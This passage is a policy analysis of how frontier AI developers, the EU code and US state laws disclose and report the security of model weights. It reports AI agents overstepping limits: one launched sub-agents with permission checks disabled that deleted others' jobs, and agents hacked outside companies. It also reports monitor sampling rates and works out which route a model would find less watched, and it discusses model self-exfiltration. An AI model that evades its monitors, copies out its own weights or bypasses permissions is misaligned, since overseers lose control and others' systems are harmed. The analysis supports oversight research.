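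OpenAI names six of the eight controls in Appendix 4 of the EU code: encryption, rate limits, staff screening, monitoring, site inspections and red-teaming. It doesn't mention a registry of copies or confidential computing, but it calls its list non-exhaustive, so the omissions are weak evidence that it lacks those controls. A thief could learn very little from the passage that isn't available elsewhere, because it gives no settings and nearly everything in it could be expected from Appendix 4.

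Meta names no specific controls. For models it rates as high risk, it promises "heightened access controls" and other protections to prevent theft or tampering. For models it rates as critical, the level above, the promise is more heavily qualified, and Meta commits to preventing theft or tampering only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". This wording is probably enough for California, which requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" weight security, but it would be hard to defend in New York, which will require a description "in detail" from January 2027. Meta also promises an overview of its weight security in the preparedness report for each major release. It published one of these reports, for its model Muse Spark, alongside the framework, according to its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

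Anthropic's ten controls in the February report are:

1. limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems
2. approval by a second employee
3. a block on unapproved software on staff computers
4. hardware keys for logging in
5. a rule that only approved devices can connect
6. a ban on storing weights outside set cloud locations
7. hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts
8. separation between networks
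9. central monitoring
10. refusal of sensitive operations from unapproved network locations

An experienced thief would expect most of these controls, but knowing about a few of them would help somewhat. For example, a thief who knows about the third control won't waste time writing malware for a staff laptop and will look for a way to misuse software that Anthropic has already approved.

The hourly re-authentication is a setting, so it belongs at level 4. Publishing it seems nearly harmless. A thief with a stolen login would have at most an hour before having to re-authenticate, and copying two terabytes in that time would require moving more than half a gigabyte a second. The bandwidth limit is meant to stop such transfers. Anthropic published the re-authentication interval and sensibly withheld the bandwidth limit.

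The company's August report discloses more about defenses for cases where the attacker might be one of its own models. Anthropic uses AI monitors to review what Claude models do inside the company, partly in case a model tries to copy its own weights out. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the security blog's commentary, reproduces the report's sampling rates. One monitor examines 25% of the consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools.

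If the monitor samples at random, it has about a 94% chance of examining at least one of ten actions of the first kind, but only about an 18% chance of examining at least one of 100 requests of the second kind. A dishonest employee, or a model that has read the report, would know that the second route is less likely to be examined. By the standards used for Fernhollow's alarm threshold, Anthropic should have kept these figures private.

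The case for publishing sampling rates is unusually strong. According to the commentary, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all happened on the traffic sampled at 0.2%. If Anthropic had written only "we monitor internal use of our models", that would have been true, but outsiders could not have known how little of that traffic was monitored.

### Who counts as an insider

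Anthropic is the only one of the three to name attackers that it doesn't claim to stop. Its February report excludes "sophisticated insiders", which a footnote defines as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. The exclusion therefore covers the employees best placed to steal the weights, including ordinary engineers with no special skill at theft, even though the term suggests trained spies.

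Anthropic requires a second employee's approval to make it harder for a lone engineer to steal the weights, but the company doesn't promise that this control is enough.

The footnote also leaves open whether staff of other companies count as insiders. Anthropic serves its models through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so their employees may be able to reach machines that process the weights. A customer couldn't tell from the definition whether Anthropic claims to be protected against a dishonest data-centre technician.

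OpenAI and Meta do not exclude any attackers, and Meta's phrase "internal and external threat actors" covers everyone from amateurs to spy agencies. There is no evidence that their security is broader than Anthropic's, though a reader might infer it from this wording. The security reviews that the *Financial Times* reported on put OpenAI at about the same level as Anthropic. A company that admits its limits at level 1 looks weaker than one that doesn't mention them, so every company has a reason to leave level 1 out.

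OpenAI's case is the odder of the two because the EU code has signatories set a Security Goal, a statement of this kind, yet the public summary of OpenAI's EU framework doesn't include one.

### From the ASL-3 report to the Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) was an early report on how a developer had put its own security standard into practice. The standard, ASL-3, included protections against misuse of the model and against theft of its weights. Anthropic's most recent model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't require ASL-3, but the company expected that later models might, so it put the protections in place early. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model to have them.

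Anthropic's policy used to define ASL-3 partly by a list of required controls. Version 3 of the policy keeps the general aims but drops the list. Anthropic explained the change in February 2026 by calling such lists "overly rigid". The company now describes its controls in its Risk Reports, which it plans to publish every three to six months.

Both the old and new documents discuss specific controls, but the old ones committed Anthropic to a list of required controls, while the new ones only describe "notable" controls. If Anthropic had dropped a required control in 2025, outsiders could have accused it of breaking its own policy. If it drops one of the ten notable controls today, it only has to describe its security accurately in the next report. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets out its plans, commits the company to protections "at least as rigorous" as today's but leaves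 it free to change the methods. Outsiders can't easily judge whether a new method is as rigorous as the one it replaced.

One reasonable argument for the flexibility is that Anthropic might find a better control than one on a fixed list, and a rule that made it keep the old one would waste money. Another is that thieves could learn from a fixed list which controls they will face for as long as the policy lasts.

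The most surprising disclosure in these documents is a May 2026 update to the *Roadmap*, in which Anthropic wrote that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" in the next one to two years. It still planned to finish the first phase of that research. Rosen, the former White House official, listed cutting systems off from outside networks among the steps for stronger protection. A foreign intelligence service can infer from the update that it probably won't face isolated networks at Anthropic before 2027 or 2028.

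That disclosure describes a missing defence, in a document where Anthropic redacted other passages. The company presumably decided that policymakers needed to know about it, or that it would surprise no intelligence service. Both explanations are plausible, but the second is easier to believe given the press reports on the two companies' security.

### Redactions that come with a notice

OpenAI's and Meta's frameworks contain no marked redactions, but Anthropic's documents contain several that concern or may concern security. The last column shows whether each notice describes the "character and justification" of the redaction as far as secrecy permits, which is the state laws' test.

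| Document | What Anthropic removed | Reason given | Against the statutory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Safety Roadmap* | Passages that it doesn't identify | Protecting "sensitive IP" and not telling attackers too much about current protections | Adequate reasons, almost no description |
| *Risk Report*, February | A whole appendix, including its title | "public safety considerations" | Names a permitted ground, describes nothing |
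| *Risk Report*, February | Part of the entry on approval by a second employee | "public safety considerations" | Names a permitted ground, and the position shows the subject |
| *Risk Report*, August | Caveats on six of the ten weight controls | The commentary mentions none | Good description |
| *Risk Report*, August | Specific weaknesses in the monitoring of Claude models, including simple ways to disable it | Keeping them out of search indexes and training data | Good description and a specific reason |

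The removed appendix is the weakest case. It comes just before the appendix on weight security, but readers can't tell whether it concerns security. It could meet the test only if even naming its subject would do harm. That is possible, but a developer could make the same claim about any redaction.

The test may not apply to Anthropic's Risk Report, because the redaction clause covers documents that the law requires. Anthropic says the report "may serve some regulatory requirements" and that separate documents address the rest. It is unclear which documents the clause covers, because one written for another purpose can also meet a legal requirement. The law firm ZwillGen notes that a system card, the technical report that companies usually publish with a new model, can satisfy California's duty to publish information about each model. If the law does not cover the Risk Reports, Anthropic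 explained its redactions voluntarily.

The six caveats are the best example of how to redact a weakness. The public learns that more than half of the listed controls have a limitation Anthropic considers too sensitive to print, which is far more informative than an unqualified list. Because Anthropic doesn't say which six controls are limited, a thief still has to guess which defence is weak.

The February report partly undoes this. Anthropic lists the same ten controls in both reports, but in February it marked a redaction at only one, approval by a second employee. A reader with both reports may suspect that this control is among the six, though the text removed in February may not have been a caveat. The public can't tell whether the number of marked controls rose from one to six because Anthropic found new weaknesses or because it became more willing to admit old ones.

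Anthropic withheld the monitoring weaknesses because the text might end up in training data. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a published description of how to switch off a monitor could become part of what the monitored model learns. A model in training may process every page of a 186-page report, including appendices that few criminals would reach. None of the laws mention models as readers, but the ground of protecting the developer's cybersecurity is broad enough to cover this risk.

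Some of Anthropic's other redactions would fit the law less well. In its Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said in general terms that it removed text because it "would directly increase misuse-related risk" or because it was commercially sensitive or proprietary "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". The second reason is broader than the legal ground of trade secrets, because many commercially sensitive facts are not trade secrets. It is also fairer in one respect, because it takes account of the public's interest and the trade secrets ground doesn't. In a later report, Anthropic used nearly the same notice but left out "directly", which makes redaction slightly easier to justify.

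Anthropic shares much of what it redacts widely inside the company. All full-time employees, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company can read the unredacted *Roadmap*, and technical staff can generally read the text removed from the Sabotage Risk Report. Outside reviewers have also seen some of the redacted material, including METR, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). These redactions therefore keep information from criminals who rely on public documents, but do little against a state that can recruit an employee. Under a strict reading of "necessary", a developer would have trouble arguing that a passage it had shared with its whole workforce was too dangerous to publish.

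Anthropic also asked a Claude model to check the August report against internal documents and to object if the company had redacted too much. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the model objected to the removal of an entire incident, which it considered among the most informative about alignment. The model argued that Anthropic could have included a more abstract version. A strict court would also object that a milder edit would have been enough. Anthropic called the criticism fair but published the report without the incident.

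### When there is nothing to redact

Anthropic published the most about the security of its weights, but ranking the companies by how little they redact would put it last. It has at least five marked redactions on or near the subject, and OpenAI and Meta have none.

Meta's sentence about "a baseline of controls" contains nothing that a thief could use, so Meta had nothing to redact and did not have to give an explanation, give notice or keep a five-year record. The law treats the company as if it had withheld nothing, but readers learn less than they would from a list of controls with every entry blacked out, which would at least show how many there were.

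The same Meta framework sets numerical thresholds for its models, such as refusing or safely answering at least 80% of the questions in a test on biological weapons. A model passes the first stage of a hacking test if it solves at least 75% of a category of simple challenges within ten attempts. Since Meta can be this exact about what its models may do, it could also have named a few of the controls that protect them.

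Meta may have good reasons for not naming the controls that protect its weights. It publishes the weights of some models, and for those, protection against theft matters only until release. Its lawyers may also see every named control as a liability, because the company must follow its own framework. Or Meta may think that naming controls helps attackers. It gives a similar reason for leaving out the detailed steps of its threat scenarios, saying that it is still working out how to balance transparency and security. No law required that one-sentence explanation, and Meta could have added a similar one about weight security.

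Companies might avoid the liability problem by separating their documents as Anthropic does. The legal duty to follow a framework applies to the document written to comply with the law. A company can describe its controls more specifically in a separate voluntary report, because a lapse in one of them doesn't automatically break that duty. The ban on misleading statements still applies to what the company writes about managing catastrophic risk. The drawback is that the company can stop publishing the details whenever it chooses.

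A document without redactions can also rest on evidence that nobody outside the company has seen. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February report and found no specific redactions that the company had asked it to comment on. But that part relied heavily on material that was not public, including internal tests and monitoring. A useful index of security disclosure would therefore have to score what a company published before what it redacted. It could rate each company from 1 to 5 on each control, and rank a redaction notice that describes the missing text above a sentence too general to need redacting.

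### Whether the companies do what they describe

The passages in the first table are all the companies' own accounts, and their level of detail doesn't show whether they are true. Fernhollow could describe two-person approval in full detail and still let engineers skip it whenever the second person was unavailable.

The best evidence on this comes from Anthropic's admissions, and it isn't reassuring. The misuse half of ASL-3 relied on automatic filters that block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web, Anthropic first released models with these filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where outside contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have caught,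 so nobody noticed for eleven months.

During that time Anthropic published its February report, which the company later wrote had not considered these platforms as a source of risk, so the published account was wrong even if nobody lied. The failure involved misuse rather than theft, but a control on weights could fail in the same way. Anthropic concluded that it was more likely to have similar problems it didn't know about.

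Another incident came closer to the weights. According to the commentary on the August report, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic neither logged nor automatically monitored that employee's AI use. Old instructions led the agent to start more agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted many other jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletions. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this. Anthropic has added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

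"Centralized security monitoring" was the ninth of the ten controls listed in February. The description was accurate but gave no figure for coverage, so readers could not have known that someone could work on a sensitive cluster without the monitoring capturing what their agents did. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, a later model, Anthropic acknowledged errors in its security processes as well as in training, monitoring and evaluation. It judged the errors tolerable for that model but wrote that the same standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models".

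These admissions make Anthropic look careless next to companies that have made none, and naming the attackers it can't stop has the same effect. OpenAI's framework mentions outside audits and security certification, which are some evidence that its general security programme works, but a company-wide certificate doesn't show who can reach the weights. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Meta's describes a control that failed. Their controls may have worked every time, or they may have failed without anyone reporting it publicly.

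## Reporting weight security to a regulator in confidence

A confidential filing goes only to officials, so in principle it can contain everything a developer would leave out of a public document. The EU relies on such filings for weight security. California, New York and Illinois use them for a few narrower subjects, and the US government proposed a national version in 2024 but never put it into force.

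### What signatories of the EU code send to the AI Office

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to give them adequate cybersecurity. Signing the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary way to show compliance. A developer that signs the safety and security chapter makes five commitments that determine who learns about its weight security:

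1. Under Measure 6.1, it sets a Security Goal, which names the attackers it means to stop.
2. Under Measure 1.4, it gives the AI Office its unredacted safety framework within five business days of approving it.
3. Under Measure 7.3, it describes in its Model Report the Security Goal, all its security measures and how they meet the goal. If it has replaced a measure listed in Appendix 4, it explains why the substitute works as well.
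4. Under Measure 7.7, it gives the AI Office the Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them.
5. Under Measure 10.2, it publishes a summary of both documents, but only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, which are risks large enough to affect the EU market or society as a whole.

A developer's Security Goal must at least cover insiders, including AI models that might copy out their own weights, and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Such groups are close to RAND's OC3. The goal covers states only as "other expected threat actors". A frontier developer should presumably expect state attacks, yet Anthropic, which has signed the code, publicly excludes many state attackers from those it claims to stop.

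### How much of Fernhollow's security would be in the report

Fernhollow's sentences at levels 1 to 3 clearly belong in its Model Report. The level 1 sentence is its Security Goal, and the controls named at level 3 are security measures.

It is less clear whether Fernhollow must report the level 4 sentence. Measure 7.3 requires "a description" of each measure and doesn't mention settings or locations. Fernhollow could write that an alarm sounds when large amounts of data leave the cluster, and omit the 200-gigabyte threshold and the Ohio site. The code ties the level of detail to the size of the risk, so the AI Office could ask for more detail about a very capable model, but only if it noticed that something was missing.

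The wording is weakest on known gaps, at level 5. Measure 7.3 requires developers to describe the limitations of their safety measures, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, but has no such requirement for security measures. Measure 10.1 also has developers keep a detailed description of their safety measures ready for the AI Office but doesn't list one for security. The Office can still request evidence of how a developer manages risk in general, which would include security.

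The AI Office could learn of the gap in the backup service in two other ways. Fernhollow has to explain how its measures meet its Security Goal, and it can't honestly do that without addressing a test in which 60 gigabytes got out. Measure 7.4 also requires it to include any available reports from outside security reviewers, though only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A company might therefore hire its testers under a strict secrecy agreement to keep a bad result from the Office, and the code doesn't clearly prevent this.

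If the testers found the gap after Fernhollow had filed its report, the company would have to update the report early only if the gap materially undermined its case that the risk was acceptable. Fernhollow would make that judgement itself. Otherwise it could leave the gap until the next regular update, which Measure 7.6 requires at least every six months for a developer's most capable models. The exceptions to that requirement include models whose capabilities and behaviour haven't changed since the last report, even if the company has since learned of a security gap.

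### Gaps in the timing

The AI Office can let a developer acting in good faith deliver its Model Report up to 15 business days late, if the developer sends an interim version at once. The interim version contains the reasons for going ahead with the model, but it doesn't have to include the security section. For the first three weeks after launch, when a stolen copy is still worth a great deal, the Office may therefore have no description of how the developer protects the weights.

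A bigger gap is that the code guarantees the regulator less information about a model that a company never sells than about one on sale, even though an unreleased model is the one a foreign state would most like to steal. A developer needs a Model Report only for a model it puts on the market, not for one it keeps for its own research. The commitment to protect weights does cover the whole life of a model, including development, and the framework that goes to the AI Office takes account of models in development and internal use. But the framework need only contain a "high-level description" of security.

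The security commitments end when the developer publishes or deletes the weights. They also don't apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. If the AI Office measured capability with a general index like Raschka's, a frontier model would lose this protection after roughly three months. That is reasonable for most models, but less so for one that has fallen behind overall but still leads in one dangerous skill.

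### What developers may remove

The three state laws let a developer redact its public framework to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity, but a developer can't withhold anything from the AI Office on either ground. Measure 7.7 allows only redactions "required by national security laws" that apply to the developer. A company can't redact a passage just because it considers it sensitive. Most frontier developers are American, however, so the United States could limit what they send the AI Office by passing a law that forbids them to disclose it.

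The rules for the public summary are much looser. Developers may remove anything that would weaken their security measures, along with "sensitive commercial information", which is broader than trade secrets. They don't have to mark or explain the removals. A summary of a Model Report must include a high-level description of security measures, a requirement Fernhollow could meet at level 2. The company doesn't have to publish a summary at all if the new model is about as safe as an earlier one that it has fully assessed.

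The condition that publication be "necessary" can also limit what the public learns. A developer could argue that telling the AI Office is enough to manage the risk of theft, so publishing the same facts is unnecessary. Someone who thinks outside experts find weaknesses that officials miss would disagree, but the developer first decides whether to publish.

### Article 78 and requests for documents

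The code places everything developers send to the AI Office under Article 78 of the AI Act. This article requires the European Commission, and everyone else who applies the Act, to keep the information they obtain confidential to protect trade secrets, investigations and public and national security, among other things. Authorities may request only what they strictly need, and they must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it.

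Article 78 is not quite a public-records exemption, because EU citizens and residents can still request documents from the Commission under a 2001 regulation. The Commission must refuse if release would undermine public security. It also normally refuses if release would harm a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest favors disclosure. A request for Fernhollow's alarm threshold would almost certainly fail. One for its Security Goal would have a better chance, since the goal reveals much less about how to break in and the public has a stronger interest in knowing it.

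These rules determine what officials may release. Whether they can keep the filings safe from hackers is a separate problem.

### Who has signed, and what has happened since August 2026

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 signatories of the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, the one relevant here. Meta is not on the list. It still has to comply with the AI Act, but it hasn't committed to sending the AI Office an unredacted Model Report. Meta also gave the least detail about its weight security in the public documents compared earlier, so the public can't count on learning much from it, and neither can the regulator unless it asks.

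Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request documents, gain access to models, order a developer to reduce risks and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before their release, which might partly make up for Model Reports arriving late.

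In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first choice of tool. It had already held such dialogues and received information from developers in the year before its enforcement powers began.

Within weeks, the AI Office turned to formal requests for information. It sent the first ones on 24 August and put additional questions to developers of the most capable models, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that she mainly wanted to know how developers reduce risks so that neither humans nor AI can steal the model. She also wanted to be sure that they protect the physical infrastructure.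 A company that ignores a request can receive another one, and then a fine.

The AI Office therefore asked about weight theft almost as soon as it could compel an answer. Earlier filings may have told it too little, or it may have been writing mainly to companies that had filed nothing. Virkkunen didn't name the recipients, but she said that not every developer had received a request, because the Commission was already in close contact with some of them. That fits the second explanation slightly better.

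In October, *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies. Lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reaches. The investigation concerns the hacking rather than how well the companies guard their weights, although an agent that can break into another company's systems is also a threat to its developer's systems.

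### The states' narrower channels

Large frontier developers in all three states must give officials a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, normally every three months. In California, developers send the summaries to the Office of Emergency Services and can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying it, according to the statute in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers need the agreement of the new office in the Department of Financial Services to use a different schedule. Illinois developers need the agreement of the state's emergency management agency.

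These summaries overlap only slightly with weight security. The definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, so a summary might cover whether a model could copy its own weights out of the company. It wouldn't have to cover theft by outsiders, because theft isn't internal use. Theft would fit under the risks from a developer's "storage" of a model, which the definition also includes, but no state requires a confidential summary of storage risks.

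New York and Illinois will also require large developers to register and to provide their ownership, addresses and contacts. Each state's agency can decide what else the form must contain, so it could ask about weight security, though a registration form would be an odd place for that question.

The other confidential channel is for reports of critical safety incidents, which are short. The states' reporting forms cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description and whether the incident involved internal use. A signatory of the EU code has to explain the chain of events and its response, and later provide a root cause analysis.

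All three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public-records laws. The exemptions differ at the edges:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also exempt | Reports from employees | Reports passed to other government bodies | Reports from employees, unredacted audit reports and auditors' notes |
| Who may receive an incident report | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Other government bodies, at the office's discretion | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies |
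| Must officials weigh the security risk before passing it on? | Yes, "strongly" | No, but they may | Yes, "strongly" |
| First public report with anonymised incident data | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

New York's office may also pass on the internal-use summaries, which the sharing rules in California and Illinois don't mention. A state exemption doesn't bind the federal government, so if California sends an incident report to a federal agency, that agency has to rely on federal exemptions to withhold it, such as the one for confidential business information.

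New York's exemption refers to internal-use reports under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably treat this as a drafting mistake. A more serious weakness is that the exemption doesn't mention frameworks. If the office used its power to collect unredacted frameworks, it would have to protect them under the state's general freedom-of-information law. That law has exceptions for trade secrets and for information whose release would endanger computer security, so Fernhollow's alarm threshold would probably be safe. But the office would have to defend each refusal to release a framework's full text, and developers could cite the uncertainty as a reason not to send it.

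The Illinois exemption has the opposite problem. It protects unredacted audit reports in the state's possession, but the law entitles the state only to redacted ones, so officials may never receive the reports that the exemption covers.

### When a theft of weights has to be reported

In all three states, accessing, copying or changing weights without authorisation is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied Fernhollow's most capable model and kept it for its own research, Fernhollow would not be legally required to tell any of the three states.

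Signatories of the EU code commit to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning, or having good reason to suspect, that their model was involved. Such breaches include "(self-)exfiltration of model weights". The code defines exfiltration as access to the weights, or their transfer out of secure storage, by an unauthorised person or by the model itself. The commitment therefore applies even if an intruder gains access to the weights without copying them.

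The difference is easiest to see in some cases that Fernhollow might face:

| What happens | EU code | The three states |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign service copies the weights and nobody is hurt | Report within 5 days | No report |
| An intruder gains access to the stored weights but copies nothing | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Somebody later uses the stolen model in an attack that injures a person | Already reported after the theft | Report within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
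| A model deceives Fernhollow's monitors and copies out its own weights | Report within 5 days | Report if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk |
| Hired testers get 60 gigabytes out through the backup service | No incident report, because they had permission | No report |

The third case may be unworkable. The deadline starts when Fernhollow discovers the incident or has good reason to believe it happened, so the company must first learn of the injury and connect it to the stolen copy. A thief has no reason to help it do so. By then, officials would have lost the months when a warning could have been most useful to other developers.

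Even if no one was injured, a theft might also be reportable under the state laws if an AI agent acting alone stole weights worth more than $1 billion. The laws treat harm from a catastrophic risk as a critical safety incident. Such harm includes more than $1 billion in loss of property, tangible or intangible, caused by a model that commits theft without meaningful human oversight. The developer could argue that it had lost nothing because it still had the original weights. In New York, a fall in the company's share price wouldn't count towards the total.

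The EU's five-day rule also has a weakness, because it covers only a "serious incident", a term that the AI Act defines and the code can't change. The definition quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025) includes death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment, but it doesn't mention theft of weights. A signatory could argue that a theft that has harmed nobody isn't a serious incident and doesn't have to be reported within five days.

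The better reading is that it must report, because the code lists exfiltration and the deadline would otherwise have very little effect. The code also requires signatories to interpret their commitments in light of its purpose of reducing systemic risks. But Meta hasn't signed, so it could rely on the Act's definition alone.

Developers already seem to interpret the duty narrowly. OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' attack on Hugging Face but, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, filed no formal report on an incident at RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers revealed that incident in September, saying OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the attempt. Herbosch (2026) argues in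 *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

Although none of these events was a theft of weights, they suggest how a confidential duty to report might work in practice, because the company decides whether an incident is serious enough to report. Outsiders could detect the activity at RubyGems, which took place on systems that OpenAI didn't control. But if someone copied weights from inside a developer's network, the developer might be the only one to notice.

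The Commission has tried to make reporting less daunting. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a template for developers of the most capable models and notes that filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

### The federal plan of 2024

The United States nearly adopted a system much like the EU's. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing the most powerful models. The companies were to report who owned and held the weights, and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them.

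In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make this routine, after a trial survey earlier that year. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold the states later adopted. Companies would have notified the bureau every quarter if they were training such a model or planned to start within six months. The bureau would then have sent them questions, including some about how they protect weights, and could have followed up on the answers.

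The proposal had two advantages over Model Reports. It would have covered models in training, so officials could have learned how a company protected a model's weights before the model launched, even if it never did. Officials would also have written the questions, so a company couldn't have left out its alarm settings by choosing to give a general description.

The bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defence. The Act makes it a crime for officials to wilfully disclose information that a company has submitted in confidence, unless the government finds that secrecy would harm national defence. Under this plan, the public would have received no information, and companies would not have had to publish even a summary.

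President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and the department never made the rule final. The Defense Production Act doesn't depend on that order, so a later administration could propose a similar rule.

No federal requirement to report weight security appears to have replaced it by early December 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, works with developers through voluntary agreements that mainly concern what the models can do. A developer may voluntarily tell the center how it guards its weights.

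California and New York can let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's, though New York would still receive copies of the reports. In Illinois, a developer that follows a federal standard with equivalent audits and incident reporting counts as complying with the whole state law. None of these provisions requires the federal standard to cover thefts that injure nobody.

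### Which details reach whom

The table compares what each system guarantees about weight security when there has been no incident or investigation. Companies can volunteer more. The levels are an interpretation of the legal texts, which don't use these categories.

| System | Reaches the public | Reaches the regulator in confidence | Can stay inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Level 2, if publication is necessary | Levels 1 to 3, and some of level 5 through outside reviews | Most of level 4, and the company's own test results |
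| California | Level 2 | Nothing further | Level 1 and levels 3 to 5 |
| New York, from 2027 | Levels 2 and 3 | Nothing further, unless the office makes a rule | Level 1 and levels 4 and 5 |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Level 2 | Nothing further, though an independent auditor sees the unredacted framework | Level 1 and levels 3 to 5, where the framework omits them |
| Commerce Department proposal of 2024, never in force | Nothing | Level 3, and more if officials asked | Whatever officials didn't ask about |

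## Whether regulators can guard and use what they are told

If Fernhollow tells a regulator about its Ohio cluster and its backup service, those details are only as safe as the regulator's own computers. The filing also achieves little unless the regulator can tell good security from bad and will make the company fix what is wrong. AI regulators have had little time to show whether they can protect and use such details. Regulators of chemical plants, power grids and nuclear reactors have collected security details for much longer, and their experience is the best guide available.

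### The break-in at the chemical plants' regulator

From June 2007 to July 2023, American sites that held dangerous chemicals sent their security details to the federal government through an online system, the Chemical Security Assessment Tool. In January 2024 an intruder broke into it. The system belonged to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the body that tells other federal agencies how to keep hackers out. In a letter to the companies, CISA (2024) listed what the intruder might have reached:

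| Files | What they contained | Nearest level of detail |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of chemicals | Which chemicals a site held, how it stored them, and the site's topography | 4 |
| Site security plans | Security measures in place or planned | 3 and 4 |
| Vulnerability assessments | Critical assets and possible weaknesses, such as poor training | 5 |
| Staff vetting records | Names and birth dates of people with access to restricted areas, or seeking it | None, but useful for choosing whom to bribe |

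On 19 January, the agency ordered federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure, a product that lets staff log in from outside the office. It followed the order on its own systems, according to a reply published by Grassley (2025), a US senator investigating the break-in. Four days after the order, the intruder got in through the agency's own Ivanti device. SC Media reported that the intruder evaded both the protections Ivanti recommended and Ivanti's tool for detecting tampering.

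The intruder installed a webshell, a small program for running commands on a machine over the web, and used it several times over two days. The agency took the system offline on 26 January, after a security researcher and one of the agency's suppliers alerted it. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the intrusion also affected a second system, which held vulnerability assessments for other kinds of critical infrastructure.

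Nobody has shown that the intruder took any files. In June, CISA told the companies that it had encrypted everything and that its investigation had found no data leaving the system and no access beyond the Ivanti device. But an April notice to Congress, which Grassley also published, said investigators had "limited visibility" into the "antiquated" system, so the agency could not rule out theft with much confidence. The agency had also left copies of the encryption keys in the same environment, although it believed the intruder could not have seen them.

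The June conclusion deserves more weight because it came after further forensic work. But even a long investigation can miss a theft if the system kept poor records. Grassley was still asking for the forensic results in March 2025.

The notice to Congress also suggested that much of the information about the plants might already be public. That may be true of the chemicals a site holds, but it is less plausible for the vulnerability assessments, since RAND's work on maps found that people don't normally publish weak points and current security practices.

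The agency could have avoided some of the exposure. CPO Magazine's *CISA Warns Chemical Facilities of Data Theft* notes that the chemical security programme expired in July 2023, so by the time of the break-in the agency had been storing the programme's security plans for six months after it ended. The agency's letter to the companies is dated 20 June, almost five months after the break-in, although it also briefed groups that represent them. A delay like that would be disastrous for Fernhollow, because a thief who knew its alarm threshold could copy the weights long before the letter arrived. Fernhollow could change the threshold in an afternoon if somebody warned it.

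Collecting less information can also make it harder to warn people. The system held records on 506,191 people, but the agency had no authority to collect their addresses, so it had to ask their employers to warn them.

### Two break-ins at the European Commission

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which confirmed two breaches in the first three months of 2026. CERT-EU (2026), the security team that serves EU institutions, described the larger one. Attackers had put malicious code into Trivy, a program that checks software for flaws, and the Commission received the altered version through its normal updates. On 19 March the attackers used it to obtain a key to one of the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts. The Commission's monitoring raised an alarm on 24 March, and the Commission secured the key the next day. By then the attackers had copied about 340 gigabytes of data, which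 an extortion group published on 28 March.

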